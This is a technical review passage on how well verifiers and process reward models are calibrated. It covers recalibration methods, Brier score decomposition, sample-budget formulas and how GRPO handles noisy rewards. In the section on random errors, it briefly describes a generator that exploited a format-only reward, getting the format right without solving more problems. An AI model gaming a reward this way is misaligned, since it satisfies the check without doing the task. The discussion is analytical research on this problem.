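Park and colleagues also tried temperature scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning. These often helped with weak generators such as Llama-3.2-1B, whose success the verifier overestimates almost everywhere, but they typically failed on AIME. The quantile head did better than all three.

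The paper's explanation is that the standard methods shift all scores in the same way, and so work only if the verifier consistently overestimates or consistently underestimates. That is too strong for isotonic regression and binning, which can lower some scores and raise others. But they cannot treat two prefixes with the same score differently. They were also fitted to success rates on MATH problems, and prefixes with the same score succeed much less often on AIME. They fail on AIME mainly because this fit does not transfer, since even a constant score near zero would have done well for the weakest generator.

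Two other verifiers show that initial calibration is a poor guide to how good a verifier can become. ReasonEval-7B was fairly well calibrated from the start, but after fine-tuning, the Qwen verifier was better calibrated than either ReasonEval-7B or Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B. ReasonEval-7B was also poor at choosing solutions. On MATH500, picking the one it scored highest out of 64 solutions by R1-Llama-8B gave an accuracy of 53%, compared with 67% for a single sample.

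### Conditional optimal transport

*Distributional Process Reward Models* (May 2026) leaves the verifier unchanged and trains a separate correction that takes the verifier's hidden state as input. A head with fixed quantiles can predict only those quantiles, and its predictions can be inconsistent, with the 60% quantile below the 50% one. The new method learns the whole quantile function using optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least total movement. For distributions over single numbers, the optimal map keeps the points in order, so the quantiles cannot cross.

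This ordering applies to the quantiles of one prefix. Different prefixes have different hidden states, so their order can change and resolution can still rise or fall.

The next table shows the percentage change in the Brier score, averaged over the same six generators. The quantile head in this comparison is a single linear layer on fixed hidden states, simpler than the version Park and colleagues trained.

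| Verifier | MATH500, transport | MATH500, quantile head | AIME, transport | AIME, quantile head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | −43.6% | −24.7% | −65.9% | −46.9% |
| ReasonEval-7B | −18.0% | −21.4% | −43.8% | −36.3% |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | −5.8% | +15.8% | +52.2% | +62.4% |

With the Qwen verifier, transport also cut ECE by an average of 69.5% on MATH500 and 51.6% on AIME. Part of its lead over the quantile head comes from using the Brier score, which favors the mean of a predicted distribution over the median. The transport method uses the mean, while the quantile head uses the median.

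Recalibration can cut the Brier score by a large percentage and still leave poor probabilities. For Llama-3.2-1B on AIME, the transport method lowered the Brier score by 96%, from 0.4488 to 0.0181, but always predicting a probability of zero would score about 0.004. That constant prediction would beat the transport method for all six generators on AIME, judging by the pass rates that Park and colleagues measured. For R1-Qwen-7B, the ECE of 0.42 after transport implies a remaining reliability error of at least 0.18.

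The paper lists as a limitation that the quality of calibration depends on the ranking quality of the original verifier. This follows mathematically if the recalibration method is a function of the score alone. For a method that reads the hidden state, it is only an empirical observation, because the hidden state may contain information that the score lacks.

The likely cause of the Shepherd verifier's decline on AIME is another limitation in the paper's list, the change from the problems used for fitting to those used for testing. Poor ranking does not explain this decline either. For R1-Qwen-7B, the verifier's Brier score rose from 0.1717 to 0.4655, and its ECE of 0.55 implies a reliability error of at least 0.30. A verifier with no ranking ability could avoid that error by always outputting the base rate.

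### Two Brier scores for the same verifier

For Llama-3.2-1B on MATH500, Park and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.2414 for the uncalibrated Qwen verifier, while *Distributional Process Reward Models* reports 0.3524. One likely reason is that they used different sets of problems. Park and colleagues tested on MATH500 itself. *Distributional Process Reward Models* calculated its "MATH500" figures on the whole calibration dataset that Park and colleagues released, which includes problems from the MATH training set that were used for fitting.

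Different problems can't fully explain the gap, though. The later paper's uncalibrated scores are higher for all six generators, and the gap is even larger on AIME (0.4488 against 0.1936 for Llama-3.2-1B), where neither study fitted anything. In the later paper, ReasonEval-7B scores 0.3629, slightly worse than the Qwen verifier, although Park and colleagues found it fairly well calibrated. The two studies probably chose prefixes or computed scores differently, but neither paper confirms this.

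It is therefore safer to compare each corrected score with the uncorrected one from the same study. The later paper's gains on MATH500 are also somewhat inflated, because many of the test problems were also used to fit the correction. Its AIME figures are not affected by this overlap.

### When the generator changes

A verifier learns success probabilities from one generator's rollouts, and developers may then use it with another. Write p₁ for a prefix's success probability with the generator that produced the labels and p₂ for its success probability with the one in use. Qiao and colleagues (October 2026) split the verifier's error into two parts:

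s − p₂ = (s − p₁) + (p₁ − p₂)

The first part is the verifier's own error, and the second is the gap between the generators, which would remain even if the verifier had learned its labels perfectly. The two parts can cancel, for example if the verifier underestimates a strong generator's chances of success and developers then use it with a weaker generator.

Rescaling can close the gap only if p₂ depends on p₁ alone. Suppose two kinds of prefix are equally common. A strong generator completes both with probability p₁ = 0.9, but a weak one completes the first kind with probability p₂ = 0.7 and the second with p₂ = 0.3. For the weak generator, a score of 0.9 has a reliability error of (0.9 − 0.5)² = 0.16. Recalibrating the score to 0.5 removes this error, but no function of the score can recover the 0.2² = 0.04 of resolution that would come from separating the two kinds, because both receive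 the same score.

Qiao and colleagues looked for the two parts separately. When the labels and the test came from the same generators, errors on familiar kinds of problems were centered on zero, but errors on an unfamiliar geometry dataset were much larger. When they switched to InternVL2.5-2B, a weak generator, the verifier overestimated success even on familiar problems. The overestimate was larger on MathVision, but both the problems and the generator had changed there.

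### A correction that favors low scores

BayesianPRM trains 20 prediction heads on one language model. A small network then assigns each head a weight for each prefix. The final step multiplies the weight of a head with score r by e^(−r/0.05), which strongly favors low scores. If two heads have equal weight and give 0.8 and 0.6, the lower one gets 98% of the weight and the final score is 0.604. If all the heads give the same score, this step has no effect.

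With InternVL3-8B as the generator, the average Brier score over four benchmarks was 0.1731, compared with 0.2090 for a standard process reward model, and ECE fell from 0.257 to 0.186. With Qwen3-VL-8B, the Brier score fell from 0.2491 to 0.2205. The final step assumes that the verifier overestimates, so lowering the scores can make them worse if the new generator is stronger than the one that produced the labels. Qiao and colleagues list this one-sided correction as a limitation.

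They also tested the case where developers can collect labels from the generator they will use. They trained each verifier on 80% of the data and used the other 20%, with new rollouts from InternVL3-8B, for the correction.

| Correction | Brier score | ECE | Best-of-16 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 0.2599 | 0.2898 | 54.47% |
| Isotonic regression | 0.2373 | 0.2801 | 55.09% |
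| Histogram binning | 0.2792 | 0.2972 | 54.36% |
| Quantile head | 0.1668 | 0.1869 | 56.01% |
| BayesianPRM | 0.1231 | 0.1264 | 56.75% |

BayesianPRM's Brier score fell from 0.1731 to 0.1231 with the same method and data split. The main change was that the labels for the last 20% now came from the right generator, so the difference between generators probably accounted for much of the earlier error.

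The three standard methods did badly even with the right generator. Binning left an ECE of 0.297, whereas on prefixes like those used for fitting it would leave one near zero. The fitting data came from the training collection and the test prefixes from four other benchmarks, so the relationship between score and success had evidently changed. As with AIME, the result is evidence that these corrections transfer poorly to new problems. It doesn't show that they would fail if developers fitted them to the problems at hand.

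The best-of-16 column gives some indirect evidence about resolution. The standard methods all adjust the same verifier's scores, and their accuracies differ by only 0.7 points, about as much as results vary between training runs. The methods that read the hidden state are 0.9 to 2.4 points higher. Repairing reliability alone should not improve selection, so these methods probably also distinguish better between solutions to the same problem.

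## Which term matters for selection, compute budgets and reinforcement learning?

Selection depends on resolution within each problem, and miscalibration doesn't affect it if the scores keep their order. A compute budget, the number of solutions to sample for a problem, depends on the probability itself, so a reliability error leads to too few or too many samples. Reinforcement learning is closer to selection, because common training methods compare solutions to the same problem, which cancels some kinds of miscalibration. But it also uses the sizes of the differences between scores, so miscalibration that changes those sizes still affects training.

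### Selection with a grader that makes random errors

Adding errors to a perfect grader at a known rate can show what selection needs. Hou (2026) did this in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, using 32 solutions to each of 512 GSM8K questions, all written by the small language model OLMo-2-0425-1B. Of these solutions, 20.9% were correct. Hou reversed the perfect grader's verdicts at random with a fixed probability, then used the altered verdicts to pick one solution per question.

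| Verdicts flipped | Best-of-32 accuracy | Share of possible gain kept | Reliability of raw verdicts | Resolution as share of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.772 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 10% | 0.531 | 57% | 0.024 | 54% |
| 30% | 0.287 | 14% | 0.153 | 11% |
| 50% | 0.211 | 0% | 0.334 | 0% |

The last two columns follow from the flip rate and a base rate of 0.21. With 10% flips, the grader accepts 0.9 × 0.21 + 0.1 × 0.79 = 26.8% of solutions. Of the accepted solutions, 70.5% are correct, compared with 2.9% of the rejected ones. Recalibration would therefore change the verdicts from 1 and 0 to 0.705 and 0.029. The resolution is 0.268 × 0.495² + 0.732 × 0.181² = 0.090, or 54% of the uncertainty of 0.166.

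Recalibrating the grader would remove all of its reliability error without changing any picks, so the accuracy loss comes from the grader's weaker ability to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.

Selection keeps a share of the gain close to the resolution share, but this is partly a coincidence. If every question had a pass rate of 0.21, selection from 32 samples would keep about 63% of the gain with 10% flips and 22% with 30% flips. Real questions vary in difficulty, and wrong acceptances hurt selection most on the hard ones.

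*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyzes this effect for a selector that picks at random among accepted solutions. Write r for the pass rate, t for the chance of accepting a correct solution and f for the chance of accepting an incorrect one. The share of solutions accepted is a = rt + (1 − r)f, and the accuracy is

(rt/a) × (1 − (1 − a)^N)

The second factor approaches 1 as N grows, so accuracy cannot exceed rt/a. With 10% flips, this limit is 90% on a question with a pass rate of 0.5 but only 16% on one with a pass rate of 0.02, even though a pool of 32 solutions to the harder question contains at least one correct solution 48% of the time. Wrong acceptances lower accuracy by at most N × f, so they have little effect in a small enough pool.

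Majority voting, which needs no verifier, reached 0.455 on the same solutions, well above the grader with 30% flips. Hou also tried checking only whether the response had the required format, which reached 0.213, about the same as choosing at random.

Learned verifiers can also select well despite poor calibration. When Shum and colleagues varied the mix of successes and failures in the training data, they tested the verifiers on attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Max at 500 software tasks:

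| Successes : failures in training | ECE | AUROC | Best-of-32 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 : 1 | 0.121 | 0.755 | 71.0% |
| 1 : 4 | 0.299 | 0.742 | 71.8% |

The verifier with more than twice the calibration error solved four more tasks, a difference small enough to be chance.

### How a probability becomes a number of samples

If each solution is correct with probability p and the samples are independent, all n samples fail with probability (1 − p)^n. To get at least one correct solution with probability C, the generator needs

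n = log(1 − C)/log(1 − p)

samples, rounded up. For C = 0.99, an error in p has these effects:

| True probability | Stated probability | Samples | Chance of at least one correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 44 | 99% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 2 | 19% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 2 | 99% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 44 | over 99.9% |

The two errors in the table add equally to the reliability term, but overestimating p loses correct answers, while underestimating it wastes computation.

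Park and colleagues used the formula to set a budget for each problem, with C = 0.99 and a maximum of 64 samples. The verifier estimated p from the problem alone, before the generator had written anything. The original, uncalibrated verifier then picked among the samples in every case, so calibration affected only the budget. For Llama-3.2-1B on MATH500, the results were:

| Budget | Samples per problem | Accuracy |
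|---|---|---|
| One sample | 1 | 0.2255 |
| Set by uncalibrated scores | 1.04 | 0.2278 |
| Set by calibrated scores | 41 | 0.4623 |
| Fixed maximum | 64 | 0.4760 |

The formula gives a budget of one sample only if p is at least 0.99. The uncalibrated verifier must therefore have assigned nearly every problem a success probability close to 1, although the generator succeeded in only 23% of attempts. The verifier's average budget was the same for all six generators, because its score for the problem alone doesn't depend on which generator will attempt it.

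With calibrated scores, the generator kept 97% of the full-budget accuracy using 64% of the samples. Most of the advantage over uncalibrated scores, though, comes from drawing 41 samples instead of one. The main comparison doesn't include a fixed budget of 41 samples for every problem, which would be a harder baseline to beat. Park and colleagues say their aim was to adapt the budget to each problem, not to outperform every other method. Their budgets were about four times as large for the hardest level of MATH500 as for the easiest.

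The benefit was smaller with Math-Shepherd as the verifier, whose uncalibrated scores gave a budget of 5.5 samples per problem. For Llama-3.2-1B, calibration raised the budget to 41 samples and accuracy from 0.32 to 0.36. For Qwen-2.5-7B, it raised the budget only to 6.7 samples, and accuracy was slightly lower (0.835 instead of 0.844).

### Why a calibrated average is not enough for a budget

Setting a compute budget also requires resolution between problems. Suppose half of the problems have a pass rate of 0.9 and half 0.1, and a verifier gives every problem 0.5. The verifier is perfectly calibrated, and the formula gives a budget of 7 samples per problem. That is more than an easy problem requires, but it produces a correct solution to a hard one only 52% of the time. Verifier A from the earlier example, which gives each problem's pass rate but cannot choose between solutions, would set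 the right budgets of 2 samples for an easy problem and 44 for a hard one.

Even if the verifier's scores don't distinguish the two kinds of problem, the budget can allow for both. The average chance that n samples all fail is (0.1^n + 0.9^n)/2, which first falls below 1% at n = 38. *Distributional Process Reward Models* sets budgets this way, averaging the chance of success over a predicted distribution of p. Park and colleagues instead put the predicted 10% quantile of p into the formula. In this example, that quantile is 0.1, which gives a budget of 44.

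*Distributional Process Reward Models* also varied the target C from 0.5 to 0.999. With uncalibrated scores from the Qwen verifier, the budget hardly changed and accuracy stayed flat. With calibrated scores, the budget varied much more, and accuracy generally rose as the budget increased.

Some reliability errors don't affect the budget. With C = 0.99 and a maximum of 64 samples, any p below 0.07 gets the maximum, so mistaking 0.001 for 0.05 doesn't change the number of samples. On AIME, where pass rates are low, budgets based on calibrated scores were 91% to 100% of the maximum, which leaves little computation to save.

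The formula also assumes the verifier recognizes a correct solution when the pool contains one. ReasonEval-7B often did not, so its picks from 64 solutions by R1-Llama-8B were worse than a single sample. Calibrating ReasonEval-7B raised the sample budget for that generator from about 5 to about 13, and accuracy on MATH500 fell from 0.63 to 0.61.

### Which changes of scale reinforcement learning cancels

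In reinforcement learning, the generator writes solutions, a verifier or checker gives each one a reward, and an update makes highly rewarded solutions more likely. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used method, samples a group of solutions to one problem and calculates an advantage for each:

advantage = (reward − group mean)/group standard deviation

A solution becomes more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. As *Checking the Checkers* (2026) explains, a variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division by the standard deviation. The table shows what happens to three solutions when their scores change but keep their order:

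| Scores | GRPO advantages | Dr. GRPO advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Original: 0.90, 0.60, 0.20 | 1.16, 0.12, −1.28 | 0.33, 0.03, −0.37 |
| Lowered by 0.1: 0.80, 0.50, 0.10 | 1.16, 0.12, −1.28 | 0.33, 0.03, −0.37 |
| Halved: 0.45, 0.30, 0.10 | 1.16, 0.12, −1.28 | 0.17, 0.02, −0.18 |
| Squared: 0.81, 0.36, 0.04 | 1.29, −0.14, −1.15 | 0.41, −0.04, −0.36 |

Both methods cancel a constant added to all the scores in a group, and GRPO also cancels multiplication by a positive constant. These constants can differ from one problem to the next. A verifier that scores every solution to a hard problem 0.3 too high has a large reliability error there, but it produces the same update as a calibrated one. Verifier A gives every solution to a problem the same score, so it produces no update.

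Neither method cancels a curved change of scale. Squaring the scores makes training discourage the middle solution instead of encouraging it, although best-of-N would still pick the same solution. Temperature scaling is also curved, so it can change the update too. But if a group has only two distinct scores, as with yes-or-no verdicts, GRPO cancels any change that keeps their order.

Under Dr. GRPO, halving all rewards halves the update. But Adam, an optimizer many developers use, largely restores the original size because it divides each update by the typical size of recent ones. If the verifier compresses its scores on only some problems, Dr. GRPO gives those problems less weight.

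GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation can also amplify noise. Suppose all eight solutions in a group are correct and their scores range from 0.90 to 0.92. The advantages will be about as large as in a group with scores from 0.1 to 0.9, even though the score differences don't reflect differences in correctness. A correct 0/1 checker would give all eight the same reward, so their advantages would be zero and the group would have no effect.

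### Random errors cost training less than selection

Hou also used the spoiled graders as rewards for GRPO and tested the trained models with the correct grader. Training with correct rewards raised accuracy from 0.183 to 0.444. The table compares how much of the possible gain survived in each use, with two training runs per grader:

| Grader | Gain kept in selection | Gain kept in training |
|---|---|---|
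| 10% flips | 57% | 91% and 106% |
| 30% flips | 14% | 61% and 83% |
| Format check only | 1% | 30% and 16% |

Only one training run used correct rewards, and the 30% result comes from an earlier training step and a different set of questions, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The difference between the uses is still large. Selection relies on one pick per question, while training averages over about 20,000 verdicts, which partly cancels random errors.

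Hou argues that GRPO removes the average effect of the flips exactly, because flips only shift and shrink the average reward. This overlooks their effect on the standard deviation in the denominator. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the average advantage of correct solutions exceeds that of incorrect ones by

J/σ

Here J is the chance of accepting a correct solution minus the chance of accepting an incorrect one, and σ is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. At a pass rate of 0.21, the signal J/σ is 2.46 with a perfect grader. It falls to 1.81 (74% of that) with 10% flips and to 0.82 (33%) with 30% flips.

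These percentages are the square roots of 54% and 11%, the resolution shares in the selection experiment. With yes-or-no verdicts, the average strength of GRPO's signal on a problem, as a fraction of its strength with a perfect grader, is always the square root of the ratio of resolution to uncertainty within that problem. Resolution therefore matters for training too, but losing some of it weakens the signal less than proportionally.

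More training can also make up for a weak signal. In Rad and colleagues' mathematical model, random errors slow learning but don't change the final accuracy as long as J is positive. With J = 0.5, training takes roughly twice as many steps. If J is negative, the generator gets worse. In their experiments, a small model writing Python code also went from improving to deteriorating as J fell below zero.

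In the model, the chance of an error depends only on whether the solution is correct. Systematic errors are more dangerous because the generator can learn to exploit them. When Hou rewarded only the format, the generator produced the right format 97% of the time, but its accuracy reached only 0.260 in one run and 0.225 in the other.

### One software verifier that made training collapse

The best-known evidence that reinforcement learning needs calibration comes from Shum and colleagues. Their two verifiers gave nearly equal selection gains, but when they were used as rewards, training improved smoothly with one and became unstable and collapsed with the other, which had a lower AUROC and a much higher ECE. Shum and colleagues conclude that both discrimination and calibration are crucial for training.

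The experiment supports a weaker conclusion, that similar best-of-N results don't guarantee similar training results. It can't show whether calibration or discrimination caused the harm, because the verifiers differed in both, and in their training data. The successful verifier learned from several sources and generators, with two successes for every failure, while the other learned from one source, with one success for every four failures.

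There is some reason to suspect that poor discrimination caused the failure. On eight randomly chosen tasks with 32 attempts each, the failing verifier gave overlapping scores to successful and unsuccessful attempts, while the other verifier separated them clearly. Best-of-32 can miss this weakness because it depends only on the top-scored attempt, whereas training uses the scores of all the attempts. The AUROC and ECE in the comparison are not computed within each problem, although the group-based method that Shum and colleagues describe compares attempts at the same task.

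A cleaner test would use the two verifiers from the training-mix comparison whose ECEs are 0.121 and 0.299. Their AUROCs differ by only 0.013, so a large difference in training results would point much more clearly to calibration as the cause.

Shum and colleagues trained a coding model with three kinds of reward: unit tests, the scores of their final verifier, and a combination of the two. The combination solved 54.8% of tasks on SWE-bench Verified, against 51.8% for tests alone. This shows that a learned verifier can add useful information to tests, but it doesn't show which property of the verifier was responsible.

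They also trained with a poorly calibrated verifier. The table shows the share of tasks solved on four other benchmarks when the reward came from a verifier alone:

| Benchmark | Final verifier | Poorly calibrated verifier |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Live (Lite) | 20.4% | 12.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 33.0% | 21.0% |
| Multi-SWE-bench Mini | 18.8% | 10.0% |
| Terminal Bench | 31.3% | 15.0% |

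The differences are large, but the poorly calibrated verifier also had a lower AUROC and learned from 5,000 examples instead of about 100,000.

Calibration has a clearer role when developers add scores to another reward. In the combined reward, an attempt that passes the tests gets 1 plus its score, a failed attempt gets its score alone, and an unfinished one gets its score minus 0.5. Group normalization cancels a rescaling of the total reward but not of the scores alone, so halving the scores would halve their weight relative to the tests. *Hybrid Reinforcement* controls this weight by normalizing a reward model's scores separately for solutions the checker accepts and solutions it rejects.

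### A gap in the theoretical argument for calibration

Shum and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to care about calibration. They claim that a calibrated score produces the same average update as the true labels when it serves directly as the reward. A constant score disproves this. Suppose a generator is equally likely to write a correct or an incorrect solution, and g is the change that makes a given solution more likely, +0.5 for the correct one and −0.5 for the incorrect one. With the true labels as rewards, the average of reward × g is

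0.5 × 1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 × (−0.5) = 0.25

With a calibrated score of 0.5 for both solutions, it is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0

The generator learns nothing from this verifier. In general, calibration ensures that the average reward is right at each score, but solutions with the same score can still differ in correctness, and the update can't favor the correct ones.

Halving every calibrated score would make the scores miscalibrated but cut the variance of the update to a quarter, so the same appendix's claim that miscalibration always increases this variance is also false.

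### Better evidence on calibration alone

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) come closer to isolating calibration in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*. They built two judges on the same 27-billion-parameter model with the same prompt. One used a specially trained output layer, and the other used the model's ordinary token probabilities. They recalibrated both judges with the same procedure, then used each to supply the rewards for training Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems with Dr. GRPO.

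| Reward | ECE during training | AUROC during training | MATH500 accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained output layer | 0.074 | 0.956 | 76.8% |
| Token probabilities | 0.141 | 0.943 | 75.5% |
| Answer key | – | – | 76.9% |
| Random | – | – | 72.8% |
| No training | – | – | 72.2% |

The ECEs differ by almost a factor of two, but final accuracy differs by only 1.3 points, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 3.1. There was one training run per reward, so a moderate effect is still possible. The less calibrated judge mostly gave scores that were too low, by 0.09 to 0.13 on average. Subtracting the group mean removes the part of this error that all solutions to a problem share.

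The better-calibrated judge also ranked solutions somewhat better. In groups with one correct solution out of eight, it put that solution first 59.3% of the time, compared with 52.3% for the other judge. Better ranking could not help in the 57% of groups where the solutions were all correct or all incorrect.

Studies that try to predict training results from other measures of verifier quality don't settle which term matters. *PRIME* (2026) found that verifiers' accuracy on its benchmark explained 94% and 92% of the variation in final performance for two sizes of generator. The verifiers ranged from small to very capable, so other qualities that improve with capability could explain part of the correlation. *Aletheia* (2026) argues that accuracy alone is often insufficient and instead compares a verifier's full ranking of the candidates with the true order.

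Agnihotri and Kapoor also trained on 1,758 hard problems, using a reward that combined the better judge's probability with partial credit for correct early steps. Accuracy on MATH500 was 74.1%, compared with 75.3% for training with the answer key, a difference that could be due to chance. They attribute the shortfall to overconfidence, since the judge's mean probability was 0.28 when only 17% of solutions were correct. But Dr. GRPO would cancel a uniform overestimate. A more likely cause is the smaller gap between rewards. Correct solutions received 0.73 on average and incorrect ones 0.41, whereas the answer key gives 1 and 0. Lowering every score by the same amount would correct the average but wouldn't widen the gap.
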